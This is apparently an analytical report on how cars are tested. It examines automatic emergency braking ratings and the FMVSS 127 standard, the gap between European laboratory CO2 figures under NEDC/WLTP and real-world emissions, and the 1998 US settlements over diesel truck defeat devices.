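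Part of this increase may come from the choice of cars, because the first group contained only small SUVs and the second included many luxury models. The Mazda CX-5 is a cleaner comparison. Its 2025 version earned a poor rating and its redesigned 2026 version a good one, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). IIHS did not require an acceptable result for its highest award until its 2026 awards, but more than 70% of the 2025 models it tested had already met that standard. Some manufacturers were probably preparing for the requirement, and others may have been improving their systems anyway.

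### Darkness and reflective clothing

IIHS began rating pedestrian braking in 2019 but only added night-time tests later, which left a more serious gap. Before those tests were added, IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) compared the crash records of cars with and without pedestrian braking. Cars with it had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer that caused injury, but it made no difference at night on roads without streetlights.

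*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* uses models on which the system was optional, so that it can compare otherwise similar cars. But buyers who pay extra for a safety feature may drive more carefully, so one of the paper's two methods also counts crashes of a type that the system can't affect. In an invented example, cars without the system have 100 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 of these other crashes, and cars with it have 73. Careful drivers would probably have fewer crashes of both types, leaving the ratio about the same. A lower ratio is therefore better evidence that the system helped than fewer pedestrian crashes alone would be.

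Streetsblog USA's *Automatic Braking Doesn't Work on Dark Streets* (2022) reports that the reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads at night, but that there was none on roads with speed limits above 50 mph. Three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen at night, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. The technology was therefore weakest in some of the conditions where people were most likely to die, so the 27% figure is a poor guide to how many lives it saved.

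Performance in the dark has since improved, at least on the test track. In 2019, AAA tested four cars at night and none avoided the dummy. In 2025, it repeated the test at 25 mph with newer versions of the same kinds of car (a Honda Accord, Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3), and they avoided the dummy in 60% of runs. The improvement is large, but AAA measured it on only four cars at one speed, with the dummy always crossing at a right angle.

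IIHS's usual pedestrian test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, missed a problem caused by clothing. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) tested three 2023 models at 25 mph, using an adult dummy in different clothes and under different street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it once.

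The table shows how much the Honda and Mazda slowed, on average, with their headlights on low beam. The brightest setting, 20 lux, is the level the US government recommends for crosswalks.

| Car and added light | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
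| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips, which were arranged similarly to those on road workers' clothing. The movement of such strips helps human drivers recognize that a person is walking. More light did not always help the cars either, as the Honda slowed much less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10.

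The Honda had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in IIHS's earlier night-time test, and its buyers had no way of knowing that it might not slow for a road worker. The Forester had earned "superior" and nearly always stopped, so the ratings ranked these two cars correctly. But two cars are too few to show whether the rating generally predicts how well a system brakes for people in unfamiliar clothing.

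AAA's results with high-visibility clothing were also mixed. By day, the cars avoided the dummy 95% of the time, according to AAA's *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection*. At night, the clothing helped in some cars, but in at least one case the system failed to detect the dummy. Because the effect differed between cars, a tester has to vary the clothing rather than mark every car down by the same amount. The tester would learn more if manufacturers didn't know in advance what the dummy would wear.

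### Ratings and real crashes

IIHS credits automatic braking with preventing as many as half of all front-to-rear crashes. Encouragingly, it found that the technology also prevented crashes at speeds above 25 mph, the limit of its original test.

However, the pedestrian study compared cars with and without a braking system, so it doesn't show whether cars rated good hit fewer people than cars rated marginal. To learn whether the ratings predict crashes, researchers would need to compare crash rates across ratings, as Teoh and Lund did for side crashes. The updated vehicle-to-vehicle test dates only from 2024, so many of the cars rated under it haven't been on the road for long.

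### The US braking standard

In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised IIHS and NHTSA that they would put automatic braking in nearly all their vehicles. They kept the promise for lighter vehicles by 2023, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now kept it for heavier ones too. However, the required performance was low. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either the 12 mph or the 25 mph test, so a car could pass the 25 mph test even if it hit the target at 15 mph.

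Congress asked for a binding standard in the infrastructure law of 2021. NHTSA adopted one in May 2024, known as FMVSS 127. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, set out its main requirements:

- A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph.
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark.
- It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

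IIHS president David Harkey told Carrier Management (2024) that the institute had specifically asked for the darkness requirement because of its own research. So a rater's findings helped shape the law. Harkey was disappointed by the September 2029 deadline, though. NHTSA had originally proposed giving manufacturers three years but gave them five, according to Shepardson (2025).

Manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider. In November 2024, the agency clarified the rules for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but denied the manufacturers' other requests (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold in February while the new administration reviewed the standard.

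On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the 2029 deadline still applies unless NHTSA makes the change final, and the public has 60 days to comment. The proposal would also clarify how far a test's speed may vary from the set speed, and add a procedure for checking that the system warns the driver of a malfunction.

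NHTSA argues that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests, 2025 models didn't consistently avoid contact at high speeds and in low light. IIHS called manufacturers' progress fast, and both can be right because they apply different standards. IIHS tests braking only up to 43 mph. A car braking equally hard from 62 mph needs about twice the distance to stop, so its sensors must detect the obstacle from much further away. IIHS also averages three runs and gives credit for slowing down, while a manufacturer has to certify that its cars will avoid the collision. A system that works in most runs can therefore earn a good rating from IIHS but still be a legal risk for the manufacturer.

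Manufacturers also object that the standard would make cars brake unpredictably. John Bozzella, who heads the Alliance, warned that companies might stop selling some models, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. He has an interest in a weaker rule, but false braking does happen. Land Line describes 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked with nothing in the way, in some cases stopping completely in a traffic lane. It is hard to say how common the problem would be in cars that met the standard, because trucks differ from cars and NHTSA is now asking for data on false braking.

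The objection also points to a weakness in IIHS's test. Every run has a real target in the car's path, so a system that brakes too readily loses no points for it. To discourage false braking, a tester also has to include situations in which the car should keep going.

Safety campaigners see no need for more time. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) says that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That is a weak argument, because "some form" includes systems that barely meet the 2016 promise. The group's argument about the harm from waiting is stronger. NHTSA has estimated that the standard will save at least 360 lives a year. A two-year delay would probably lead to some avoidable deaths, though perhaps fewer than 720, because some manufacturers will meet the requirements early.

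### Systems that help with the driving

Automatic emergency braking intervenes only when a collision is close. Other driver-assistance systems are active for much longer and may steer the car or control its speed while the driver remains responsible. A system that steers well for an hour may lead the driver to stop watching the road. A tester who measures only the steering could then give the best score to a car whose driver is least prepared to take over.

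Euro NCAP's 2026 rules count lane support towards Crash Avoidance and driver monitoring towards Safe Driving, so excellent lane support can't make up for very poor monitoring. Besides the eye and head tracking needed for five stars, Euro NCAP requires the car to adjust the sensitivity of its assistance to the driver's state, which might mean warning a distracted driver earlier. Cars can earn extra credit for recognising signs of drug or alcohol impairment, or for stopping safely if the driver becomes unresponsive.

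Euro NCAP now assesses assistance systems in real driving as well as on a test track. Drivers had complained about annoying warnings and intrusive steering, and a system can't prevent crashes if people switch it off. The score therefore depends partly on how smoothly lane support works.

The US government's new ratings are narrower. They add blind-spot warning, blind-spot intervention, lane-keeping assistance and pedestrian braking (NHTSA, 2025). All four concern what the car detects and does, not whether the driver is paying attention.

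Euro NCAP's approach makes sense, but the rules are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce crashes. Their effect will also be hard to measure. If people mainly use a steering system on motorways, where crashes are rarer per kilometre, cars will appear safer with it on even if it does nothing. A fairer study would compare the same model, on similar roads, before and after the manufacturer improved its driver monitoring.

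### When the software changes after the test

To compare systems fairly, testers have to control which version they test and how they set it up. AAA chose a 2024 Accord only after Honda confirmed that the car had its latest pedestrian system. AAA also had dealers calibrate the sensors on every car except the Tesla, which didn't need calibration, and it avoided the most sensitive warning settings. The results therefore apply to well-maintained cars, and a car with a misaligned camera might do worse.

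IIHS limits some ratings and awards by build date. Its 2026 award for the Genesis G80, for example, covers only cars built after June 2025. This works when a manufacturer changes a part on the production line, but less well when it can update software over the air, by sending a new version to cars already on the road. Two cars built on the same day may then have different braking software, and the build date won't show which one matches the car IIHS tested.

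A software update can make a car safer or less safe. If a manufacturer found out why its system did not respond to reflective strips, it might be able to fix every car it had already sold, which it could never do with a weak front structure. But if owners complain about false braking, the manufacturer might change the software to require stronger evidence of an obstacle before braking. The complaints may stop, but the car may also brake too late for a pedestrian it would previously have avoided. The car's published rating would stay the same unless someone tested it again.

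Testers could publish the software version with each rating and require manufacturers to report any update that affects braking. After such an update, they could repeat a few of the most revealing runs instead of the whole test.

Simulation would make retesting cheaper, and Euro NCAP already uses it for crash protection. But simulating a braking test means reproducing both what the camera and radar would detect and how the car would move. IIHS couldn't explain why the Honda and Mazda systems had trouble with reflective strips, and a simulation that engineers had checked only against tests with a dummy in black clothing could easily have failed to reproduce the problem.

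## Permitted laboratory flexibility and the gap in carbon dioxide figures

In Europe, cars' official carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions fell for years while their emissions on the road barely changed. The laboratory procedure gave manufacturers so much freedom that they could lower the result by preparing the car carefully, without breaking a rule or using a defeat device.

CO2 is easier to check on the road than NOx, which requires instruments on the exhaust. Nearly all the carbon in fuel turns into CO2 when the fuel burns, so anyone can calculate a car's CO2 emissions per kilometre from the fuel it has used and the distance it has driven. The *lab-to-road gap* is the percentage by which CO2 emissions in ordinary driving exceed the official figure. A car with an official figure of 100 grams per kilometre (g/km) that emits 120 g/km on the road has a gap of 20%.

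### A test from before CO2 mattered

*The WLTP* (Mock, Kühlwein and colleagues, 2014) traces the European test cycle back to the 1960s and 1970s. The original cycle covered only city driving, at up to 50 km/h, and laboratories used it to measure air pollutants but not CO2. In the 1990s the EU created the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) by adding a faster section, in which the car reaches 120 km/h for 11 seconds.

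Laboratories later used the NEDC to measure CO2 as well, but much less depended on the result until 2009, when the EU set binding limits on the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. Penalties could run to millions of euros. Many European governments also tax cars according to their official CO2 figure. Manufacturers now had a strong reason to lower that figure by every gram the procedure allowed.

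### What the procedure allowed

Before the laboratory test, engineers had to measure the car's *road load*, the resistance it meets from the air, its tyres and its moving parts. They let the car coast on a track and timed how quickly it slowed down. The laboratory then set its rollers to resist the wheels by the same amount. If the car had rolled unusually freely on the track, its engine had to do less work in the laboratory.

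The rules did not specify wheel alignment or brake settings, so engineers could adjust both to reduce drag. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2012) found that realistic road loads were 24–66% higher than the type-approval values. Regulators did not verify the manufacturers' values, and the public could not see them.

A manufacturer had to test with the type of tyre it offered that had the highest or second-highest rolling resistance. This rule was stricter than the later test's. But the manufacturer could choose the tyre pressure, heat or age the tyres beforehand, and use tyres with only half their tread left, which roll more easily than new ones.

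Laboratories sorted cars into weight classes instead of simulating each car's actual mass. According to a presentation published by the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, laboratories treated every car heavier than 2,210 kg as if it weighed 2,270 kg, so a 2,600 kg car was tested as if it were 330 kg lighter. Mock and colleagues expected the classes to make almost no difference to the fleet average, presumably because some cars were rounded up and others down. Leaving out optional equipment mattered more, because ignoring the weight of a sunroof or a tow bar can only lower the result.

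Manufacturers could also fully charge the car's battery before the test. The engine then burned less fuel because it needed to do little work to drive the alternator, which generates the car's electricity. In ordinary driving, the engine has to replace the electricity the car uses.

The test room and the area where the car stood beforehand could be anywhere from 20 to 30°C. A warm engine has less friction to overcome. Mock and colleagues estimated that lowering the test temperature from 23°C to 14°C, which is closer to the European average, would add about 2 g/km to an average carbon dioxide figure of 100 g/km.

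The driver kept the air conditioning and entertainment system off. Stop-start systems, which turn the engine off when the car is stationary, stayed on and lowered the measured carbon dioxide considerably, because the NEDC includes a lot of stationary time. Stop-start does save some fuel in traffic, so this is closer to designing to the test than to using a flexibility.

Finally, the rules included tolerances for random error. The driver could be 2 km/h above or below the prescribed speed, and a manufacturer could declare 100 g/km if the laboratory had measured 104. Random errors should make some results too high and others too low, but a manufacturer could use every tolerance in its own favour.

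The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2013), a non-profit research group, stressed that nothing in its analysis suggested manufacturers had "done anything illegal". Mock and his ICCT colleagues also argued that regulators had never intended the tolerances to shift results systematically. Manufacturers could therefore have stayed within the law and still produced official figures that misled buyers.

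The combined effect was large. In TNO's (2016) own tests of 14 cars, NEDC results were generally about 20 g/km above the declared values, when the average new car's official figure was about 120 g/km. That difference came from the laboratory test alone, so any reduction from an optimistic road load was additional.

### Measuring the gap from fuel records

ICCT began in 2012 with 28,000 cars from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers record the fuel they buy and the distance they drive. It later added data from fuel cards, company fleets, motoring magazines and similar websites in other countries. ICCT's *Real-world fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of new passenger cars in Europe* (2016) summarises records for about a million cars from 13 sources. The average gap had grown from 9% for 2001 cars to 42% for 2015 cars. (Spritmonitor alone gave about 7% for 2001.)

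People who record every tank of fuel are not typical drivers, and some probably try harder than most to save fuel. Company-car drivers may have the opposite bias, because many don't pay for their own fuel and they drive more on motorways. ICCT gave private and company cars equal weight. The next year's update, *From laboratory to road* (Tietge, Mock and colleagues, 2017), reported gaps of 39% for private cars and 45% for company cars, with individual sources ranging from 32% to 59%. The average of 42% is therefore only approximate.

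The increase in the gap is better established than its size, because the gap grew in all 14 sources that Tietge and colleagues used. Biases in the sources could have produced this increase only if they had grown every year. Spritmonitor users who described their driving as economical had a gap about 7 percentage points smaller than users with a balanced style, and fast drivers had a gap about 9 points larger. But the proportions of these groups hardly changed, and the gap grew in all of them.

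Some of the gap's growth comes from the fall in official figures, which makes the same difference in grams a larger percentage. Tietge and colleagues calculated that if official figures had stayed at their 2001 level, the gap in the Spritmonitor data would have grown from 7% to 29% instead of to 40%. This effect therefore accounts for about a third of the increase.

The timing of the rest suggests that it comes from the cars and not their drivers, whose habits don't suddenly change when a manufacturer replaces a model. Peter Mock noted in ICCT's press release on its 2014 report that, for cars introduced after 2009, the gap grew by an average of 60% with each new model generation or major facelift.

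### How much was due to flexibilities?

Ligterink, Smokers and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting analysis on real-world light-duty vehicle CO2 emissions*, are more cautious about blaming flexibilities. Their study, which TNO carried out for the European Commission with two ICCT researchers, attributed the gap to four causes of similar size:

- the weather, driving and vehicle weights found on real roads
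- equipment that the test leaves out
- favourable testing within the permitted limits
- technology that works better on the NEDC than on the road

Only the last two had grown since 2007, so they can explain why the gap widened even if they make up only about half of it. Tietge and colleagues cite a higher estimate, in which tolerances and flexibilities alone account for more than half of the gap. According to Zemo Partnership's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'*, an earlier TNO study attributed at least a third of the official reduction in CO2, or 9 g/km, to flexibilities.

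Ligterink and colleagues also concluded that the small gap in the early years was "accidental". The NEDC gave too much weight to idling and cold starts, which made its results too high, and too little to fast driving, which made them too low. These errors seem to have roughly cancelled out. Stop-start systems and better cold-start strategies then reduced emissions in the conditions that the test overemphasised. An official figure can thus be nearly accurate only because its errors offset each other, and it may become inaccurate once manufacturers work to lower it.

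### What was left of the official reduction

The average official figure for new cars fell from 170 g/km in 2001 to 118 g/km in 2016, a drop of 52 g/km or about 31%. To estimate emissions on the road, multiply each figure by one plus the gap:

- In 2001, 170 × 1.09 = 185.3 g/km.
- In 2016, 118 × 1.42 = 167.6 g/km.

The reduction on the road was therefore 17.7 g/km, or about 10%, which was only about a third of the official reduction. Tietge and colleagues, using only the Spritmonitor gaps, estimated that emissions on the road fell from 181 to 165 g/km, nearly all of it before 2010. Yet official figures fell faster after the EU adopted its limits, by about 3% a year instead of 1%, so someone looking only at those figures would have thought the limits were working very well.

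The gap also cost drivers money. If a car officially consumes 5.1 litres per 100 km but actually uses 42% more, it burns about 320 extra litres over 15,000 km a year. At €1.30 a litre, that costs the driver a little over €400 a year.

### What the new test changed

The recitals of the EU regulation that replaced the NEDC, as reproduced by EU Monitor, describe the NEDC's CO2 figures as "no longer adequate". A United Nations working group started developing the new test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), in 2008, and the EU began using it for new models in September 2017. According to Mock and colleagues, industry representatives were more than half of those attending the UN meetings, and only two groups present were independent of both industry and government. Even so, the new procedure closed many of the loopholes.

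The WLTP has a faster cycle with less idling. The test weight includes optional equipment and some payload, and the laboratory simulates the car's own weight instead of a weight class. Engineers must use the specified tyre pressure and normal wheel alignment, and they can't adjust the brakes by hand or charge the battery before the test. The procedure gives each car its own CO2 figure. The laboratory tests the versions of a model that need the most and the least energy, and the manufacturer calculates the figures for the versions in between from their weight, tyres and aerodynamics.

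Tsiakmakis, Fontaras and colleagues (2017), in *From NEDC to WLTP*, simulated the conventional cars sold in 2015 and predicted that their carbon dioxide figures would be 21% higher on average under the new test, WLTP, than under NEDC. Dornoff, Tietge and Mock (2020), in *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values*, found the same 21% difference in the official data for about 3.8 million cars from 2018. Most of this increase was a correction, because changing the test didn't make the cars emit more.

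*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) compared Spritmonitor records with NEDC and WLTP figures. For 2018 cars, the gap was 32.7% against the NEDC figures and 7.7% against the WLTP figures. The WLTP gap rose to 14.1% for 2022 cars. ICCT's 2020 paper had put the 2018 WLTP gap at about 14%, which would have meant no increase, but that estimate used only 526 cars, compared with about 15,200 in the 2024 paper.

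### The same tricks in reverse

The increase after 2018 looks as if manufacturers were learning to exploit the new test, as they had the old one, but it may also be a result of how the EU converted its CO2 limits from the NEDC to the WLTP. For 2021–2024, the EU based each manufacturer's new limit on the ratio between its declared WLTP and NEDC figures in 2020. For a few years, a manufacturer could therefore get an easier limit later by declaring a *higher* WLTP figure.

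Some manufacturers evidently tried to inflate their WLTP figures. According to the 2020 paper, a European Commission study found that declared WLTP figures were on average 4.5% higher than measured ones, and in some cases 13% higher. For two of the cars the Commission examined, the WLTP test began with a discharged battery and the stop-start system off. The Commission responded in December 2018 by requiring manufacturers to use all fuel-saving devices in both tests. The EU also based its limits for 2025 onwards on measured figures rather than declared ones.

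Inflated official figures would have made the gap in 2018 look too small. If they were 4.5% too high, the 7.7% gap would have been about 12.5% without the inflation. That is close to the 12.3% that Dornoff and colleagues found for 2021 cars, when manufacturers no longer had this reason to overstate emissions. The calculation is rough because the 4.5% may not apply to all 2018 cars, but it suggests that the WLTP may not have deteriorated as fast as the growing gap implies.

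### Fuel meters in the cars

Since 2021, new combustion-engine and hybrid cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records how much fuel they use over their lifetime. Workshops can read the meter during maintenance, with the owner's consent, and some cars send the data to the manufacturer wirelessly. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) analysed data from nearly 8 million cars in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*. Excluding plug-in hybrids, the gap between official and real-world CO2 figures was 18% for 2021 cars and 19% for 2023 cars.

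This is much higher than the 11–12% that the same report calculated from Spritmonitor. Company cars probably explain a lot of the difference, since they make up around 60% of new registrations in Europe but are rare on Spritmonitor. The meters are therefore probably the better guide for the average new car.

The meter data have weaknesses too. All the published records came through manufacturers, and they cover 42% of the relevant cars from 2021 but only 13% from 2023. Still, the Commission's researchers got nearly the same gap when they calculated it across the whole fleet instead of car by car.

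| ICCT report and data | Gap for 2001 cars | Late NEDC gap | WLTP gap for 2018 cars | Latest WLTP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT (2016), 13 sources | 9% | 42% (2015 cars) | – | – |
| Dornoff and colleagues (2020), Spritmonitor | 8% | 39% (2017 cars) | 14% | – |
| Dornoff and colleagues (2024), Spritmonitor | under 10% | 37% (2016 cars) | 7.7% | 14.1% (2022 cars) |
| Díaz and colleagues (2026), Spritmonitor | 4% | 37% (2016 cars) | 8% | 12% (2023 cars) |
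| Díaz and colleagues (2026), fuel meters | – | – | – | 19% (2023 cars) |

Some of the differences between reports come from small choices. The 2026 report converted litres of fuel into CO2 using factors about 2–3% lower than those in the 2024 report. That change alone would reduce a gap of 14.1% to between 11% and 12%. Comparisons between years are therefore more reliable when both figures come from the same report.

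### Plug-in hybrids

The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery that the owner can charge from a socket. According to Díaz and colleagues, plug-in hybrids' emissions on the road were 265% above the official figure for 2021 cars and 401% above it, or about five times as high, for 2023 cars.

A plug-in hybrid emits little or nothing while it runs on its battery, so its average emissions depend on how often the owner charges it, which no laboratory can measure. The official procedure tests the car once with a charged battery and once with an empty one, then combines the results using a *utility factor*, the assumed share of distance driven in the mode that draws down the battery. This factor comes from a standard curve and rises with the car's electric range.

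Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 g/km on its engine. If the utility factor is 85%, only 15% of the distance counts at 150 g/km, and the official figure is 22.5 g/km. If the owner drives only 25% of the distance on the battery, the car emits 112.5 g/km, five times the official figure, even if both laboratory measurements were accurate.

A bigger battery can widen the gap. It increases the electric range and therefore the assumed share of electric driving, so the official figure falls even if the owner never plugs the car in. In 2017, Tsiakmakis and colleagues predicted that the WLTP would raise the figures for conventional cars, leave those for plug-in hybrids about the same on average, and lower those for plug-in hybrids with large batteries.

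For cars with engines from 2021 to 2023, the average gap is 18% without plug-in hybrids and 47% with them. Comparing that 47% with the 42% under the NEDC is misleading because the older data included far fewer plug-in hybrids. ICCT averages each car's percentage, so even a few plug-in hybrids with tiny official figures raise the average considerably.

The average official carbon dioxide figure for new cars in the EU fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16% and estimated road emissions by only 1%. Nearly all the reduction on the road came from people buying electric cars rather than from better engines or plug-in hybrids.

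### Comparing cars or predicting their emissions

Manufacturers can reasonably reply that a laboratory test is for comparing cars, not for predicting how much fuel each driver will use. Two people can get very different results from the same car, and road test results vary with traffic and weather. Tietge and colleagues, who do not side with the manufacturers, agree that controlled conditions are important for comparing results. Before the WLTP came in, Kadijk and Cuelenaere, two TNO researchers, predicted that its fuel figures would not match drivers' experience either.

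This is a good answer to a driver who complains about a gap of 10%. But a test can compare cars fairly only if the gap is similar for all of them. In the meter data, the average gap for 2021–2023 cars, again without plug-in hybrids, was 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault. With those gaps, a Toyota and a Renault that both had an official figure of 120 g/km would emit about 131 and 151 g/km on the road. Some of this difference may come from who buys each make and where they drive, but a buyer would be wrong to assume that the two cars use the same amount of fuel.

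The reply is weaker still when governments use the figures to set taxes and limits. They can do this without knowing exactly what each car emits, but they need emissions on the road to fall roughly in line with the official average, which didn't happen from 2010 to 2016.

Ligterink and colleagues concluded that no test protocol can guarantee realistic figures by itself, and recommended monitoring cars in use, which the meters make possible. EU rules call for a change to the utility factor in 2027. The Commission also has to assess by the end of 2026 whether it could adjust manufacturers' CO2 results from 2030 if their gaps grow.

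ICCT has proposed a way to do this as early as 2027. In one of its examples, a manufacturer's petrol cars have an official average of 80 g/km, and their gap has grown from 12% to about 18%, so they would emit about 94.4 g/km on the road. The proposal adds 3.8 g/km to make up for excess emissions from cars sold four years earlier, then divides the total of 98.2 by 1.12, the original gap. The manufacturer's average would count as 87.7 g/km instead of 80. The manufacturer could still look for flexibilities in the laboratory, but it would gain much less from them.

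## Defeat devices in trucks and the 1998 settlement

European carmakers lowered their official CO2 figures largely by preparing cars carefully for the laboratory, which was legal. In October 1998 the US government alleged, more seriously, that seven makers of diesel truck engines had used software that kept NOx low during the official test and let it rise to as much as three times the limit on the highway.

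### What US law forbids

The American definition of a defeat device starts with the *auxiliary emission control device*, which is any element of an engine's design that senses something, such as speed, temperature or gear, and adjusts the emission controls in response. These devices are legal in themselves, and engines need some of them to start in the cold or avoid overheating. One becomes a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions common in normal use.

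There are exceptions. eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists four for heavy-duty engines:

- The official test substantially includes the conditions in question.
- The device protects the vehicle against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The engine is for an emergency vehicle, such as an ambulance, that must not lose power.

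The first exception makes sense because the test result will include the extra pollution if the test covers those conditions. The 1998 settlement used the first three exceptions but not the fourth.

Manufacturers must also describe every auxiliary device on the engine when they apply for a certificate, and EPA uses the descriptions to look for defeat devices, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc*. A newer rule, eCFR's *§ 1036.115 Other requirements*, goes further and allows an exception only if the manufacturer identified the device in its application. A manufacturer that hides a device can therefore break the law even if the engine needs it. If EPA investigates a design, the eCFR requires the manufacturer to show that it contains no defeat device.

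### How the engines changed on the highway

Manufacturers certify heavy truck engines separately from the trucks. The certification test simulated stop-and-go city driving, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Gautam (2002), in *In-Use, On-Road Emissions Testing of Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, traces the test to studies of traffic in New York and Los Angeles in the 1970s. Long-distance trucks, however, spend much of their time cruising at a steady speed.

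By the late 1980s, computers controlled when each cylinder received its fuel. Injecting the fuel slightly earlier gets more work out of it, but also makes it burn hotter and produce more NOx. According to the government, the software used the low-NOx timing in the test and the fuel-saving timing on the highway. Caterpillar's settlement calls its versions of this software "Cruise Mode Strategies".

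The limit was 4.0 grams of NOx per brake horsepower-hour, the work an engine does by delivering one horsepower for an hour. EPA alleged that engines sold from 1987 to 1998 emitted two to three times the limit on the highway. A truck that needs 240 horsepower to cruise would emit just under 1 kg of NOx an hour at the limit, and nearly 3 kg at three times the limit.

Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* gives EPA's account of how it discovered the defeat devices. In 1997 one company's engine failed the emissions test, and the company had to let EPA examine it. Laboratory tests more rigorous than usual showed that the engine polluted much more than it should. Around the same time, EPA began measuring emissions from moving trucks with portable devices it called "rovers". EPA then questioned other manufacturers and found that defeat devices were common.

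### The settlement of October 1998

On 22 October 1998 the government announced settlements with Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Renault and Volvo. EPA's *Caterpillar, Inc. Diesel Engines Settlement* puts the number of engines at 1.3 million and the civil penalty at $83.4 million, then a record for an environmental case. The penalty works out at about $64 an engine.

The settlement cost more than $1 billion in total. DieselNet's *US diesel engine makers reach $1 billion deal with the EPA* (1998) reports that at least $850 million was for cleaner new engines, engine rebuilds, pickup recalls and new testing, and $109 million was for environmental projects. For large trucks, manufacturers had to supply kits that would lower NOx when a workshop next rebuilt the engine, but EPA did not order a recall.

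The manufacturers also got time. Caterpillar told the government that it could not remove its timing strategies immediately without damaging engines so badly that nobody would buy them. It was therefore allowed to keep using some of them until October 2002, subject to interim limits. In exchange, it and most of the others had to meet the 2004 emission standard by the same date, 15 months early. Under different terms, Navistar had to cut NOx emissions by at least an additional 40,000 tons and could choose among several ways to do it, according to the Federal Register (1998).

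Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel later asked the court for more time. They estimated the cost of a compliant engine at $14,189, while EPA estimated $8,943, and they warned that truck fleets would stock up on old engines before the deadline. EPA recalculated the benefits using many of the manufacturers' figures and still found that the early deadline would prevent more than a million tons of NOx over 25 years. The court refused the request in September 2002. Cummins had opposed any delay because it had spent heavily to meet the deadline, and a delay would have put it at a disadvantage to competitors that had not.

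EPA forecast that the settlement would prevent 75 million tons of NOx emissions by 2025. It had originally projected only 1.2 million tons from the early deadline, so nearly all of the reduction must come from removing the timing strategies and from the other measures. If EPA was right about the law, much of this was pollution that the manufacturers should never have caused.

### Did the test allow it?

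The manufacturers denied breaking the law, and because they settled, no court decided whether they had. They argued that EPA's regulations did not clearly prohibit the timing strategies and that the agency had known about them for years. An official of the American Trucking Associations, whose members bought the engines, said EPA had known for seven to nine years. Margo Oge, who ran the relevant EPA office, told Transport Topics that the agency learned of the practice only in 1997 and that no company had disclosed it.

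The settlements are poor evidence of guilt, because even a company with a good defence might have settled. EPA had issued only conditional certificates for 1998 engines, and a manufacturer without a certificate for 1999 would have had to stop production. A vice president of Mack complained that EPA "held a gun to our head".

Still, the timing software changed how the engine ran on the highway, unlike the test flexibilities that European carmakers used. Passing the test was also not enough to comply with the law, which separately prohibited weakening the emission controls in normal use. Highway cruising is normal use for a long-distance truck, and saving fuel is not one of the exceptions.

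The defence is stronger on blame. If EPA had known about the software and kept issuing certificates, the manufacturers could reasonably have believed it was allowed. Their certificate applications might have shown who was right, but the cases were settled, so nobody tested that evidence at trial.

The exception for protecting the engine is harder to apply. Caterpillar's settlement let it keep interim strategies for starting the engine, preventing damage, limiting wear at sustained high speed, and controlling unburned fuel in cold weather. Some of these come close to the legal exceptions, and an engineer could easily make a strategy broader than the engine needs. By 2002 Caterpillar was accusing competitors of using defeat devices, although EPA had approved their systems as protection against condensation and overheating. The court ruled that Caterpillar couldn't bring that complaint under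 its settlement.

A regulator can reduce this uncertainty by stating what it expects between the points of a test. For marine engines, the eCFR now includes a note that emission control should generally be similar inside and outside the official test conditions.

### Limits outside the test cycle

The settlements added limits that did not depend on the old city cycle. A supplementary laboratory test at steady speeds covered the kind of driving the old test had missed. The more important change was a *not-to-exceed* limit, which applied across a zone of engine speeds and loads. Testers no longer had to follow a fixed sequence, so the software could not rely on recognising one.

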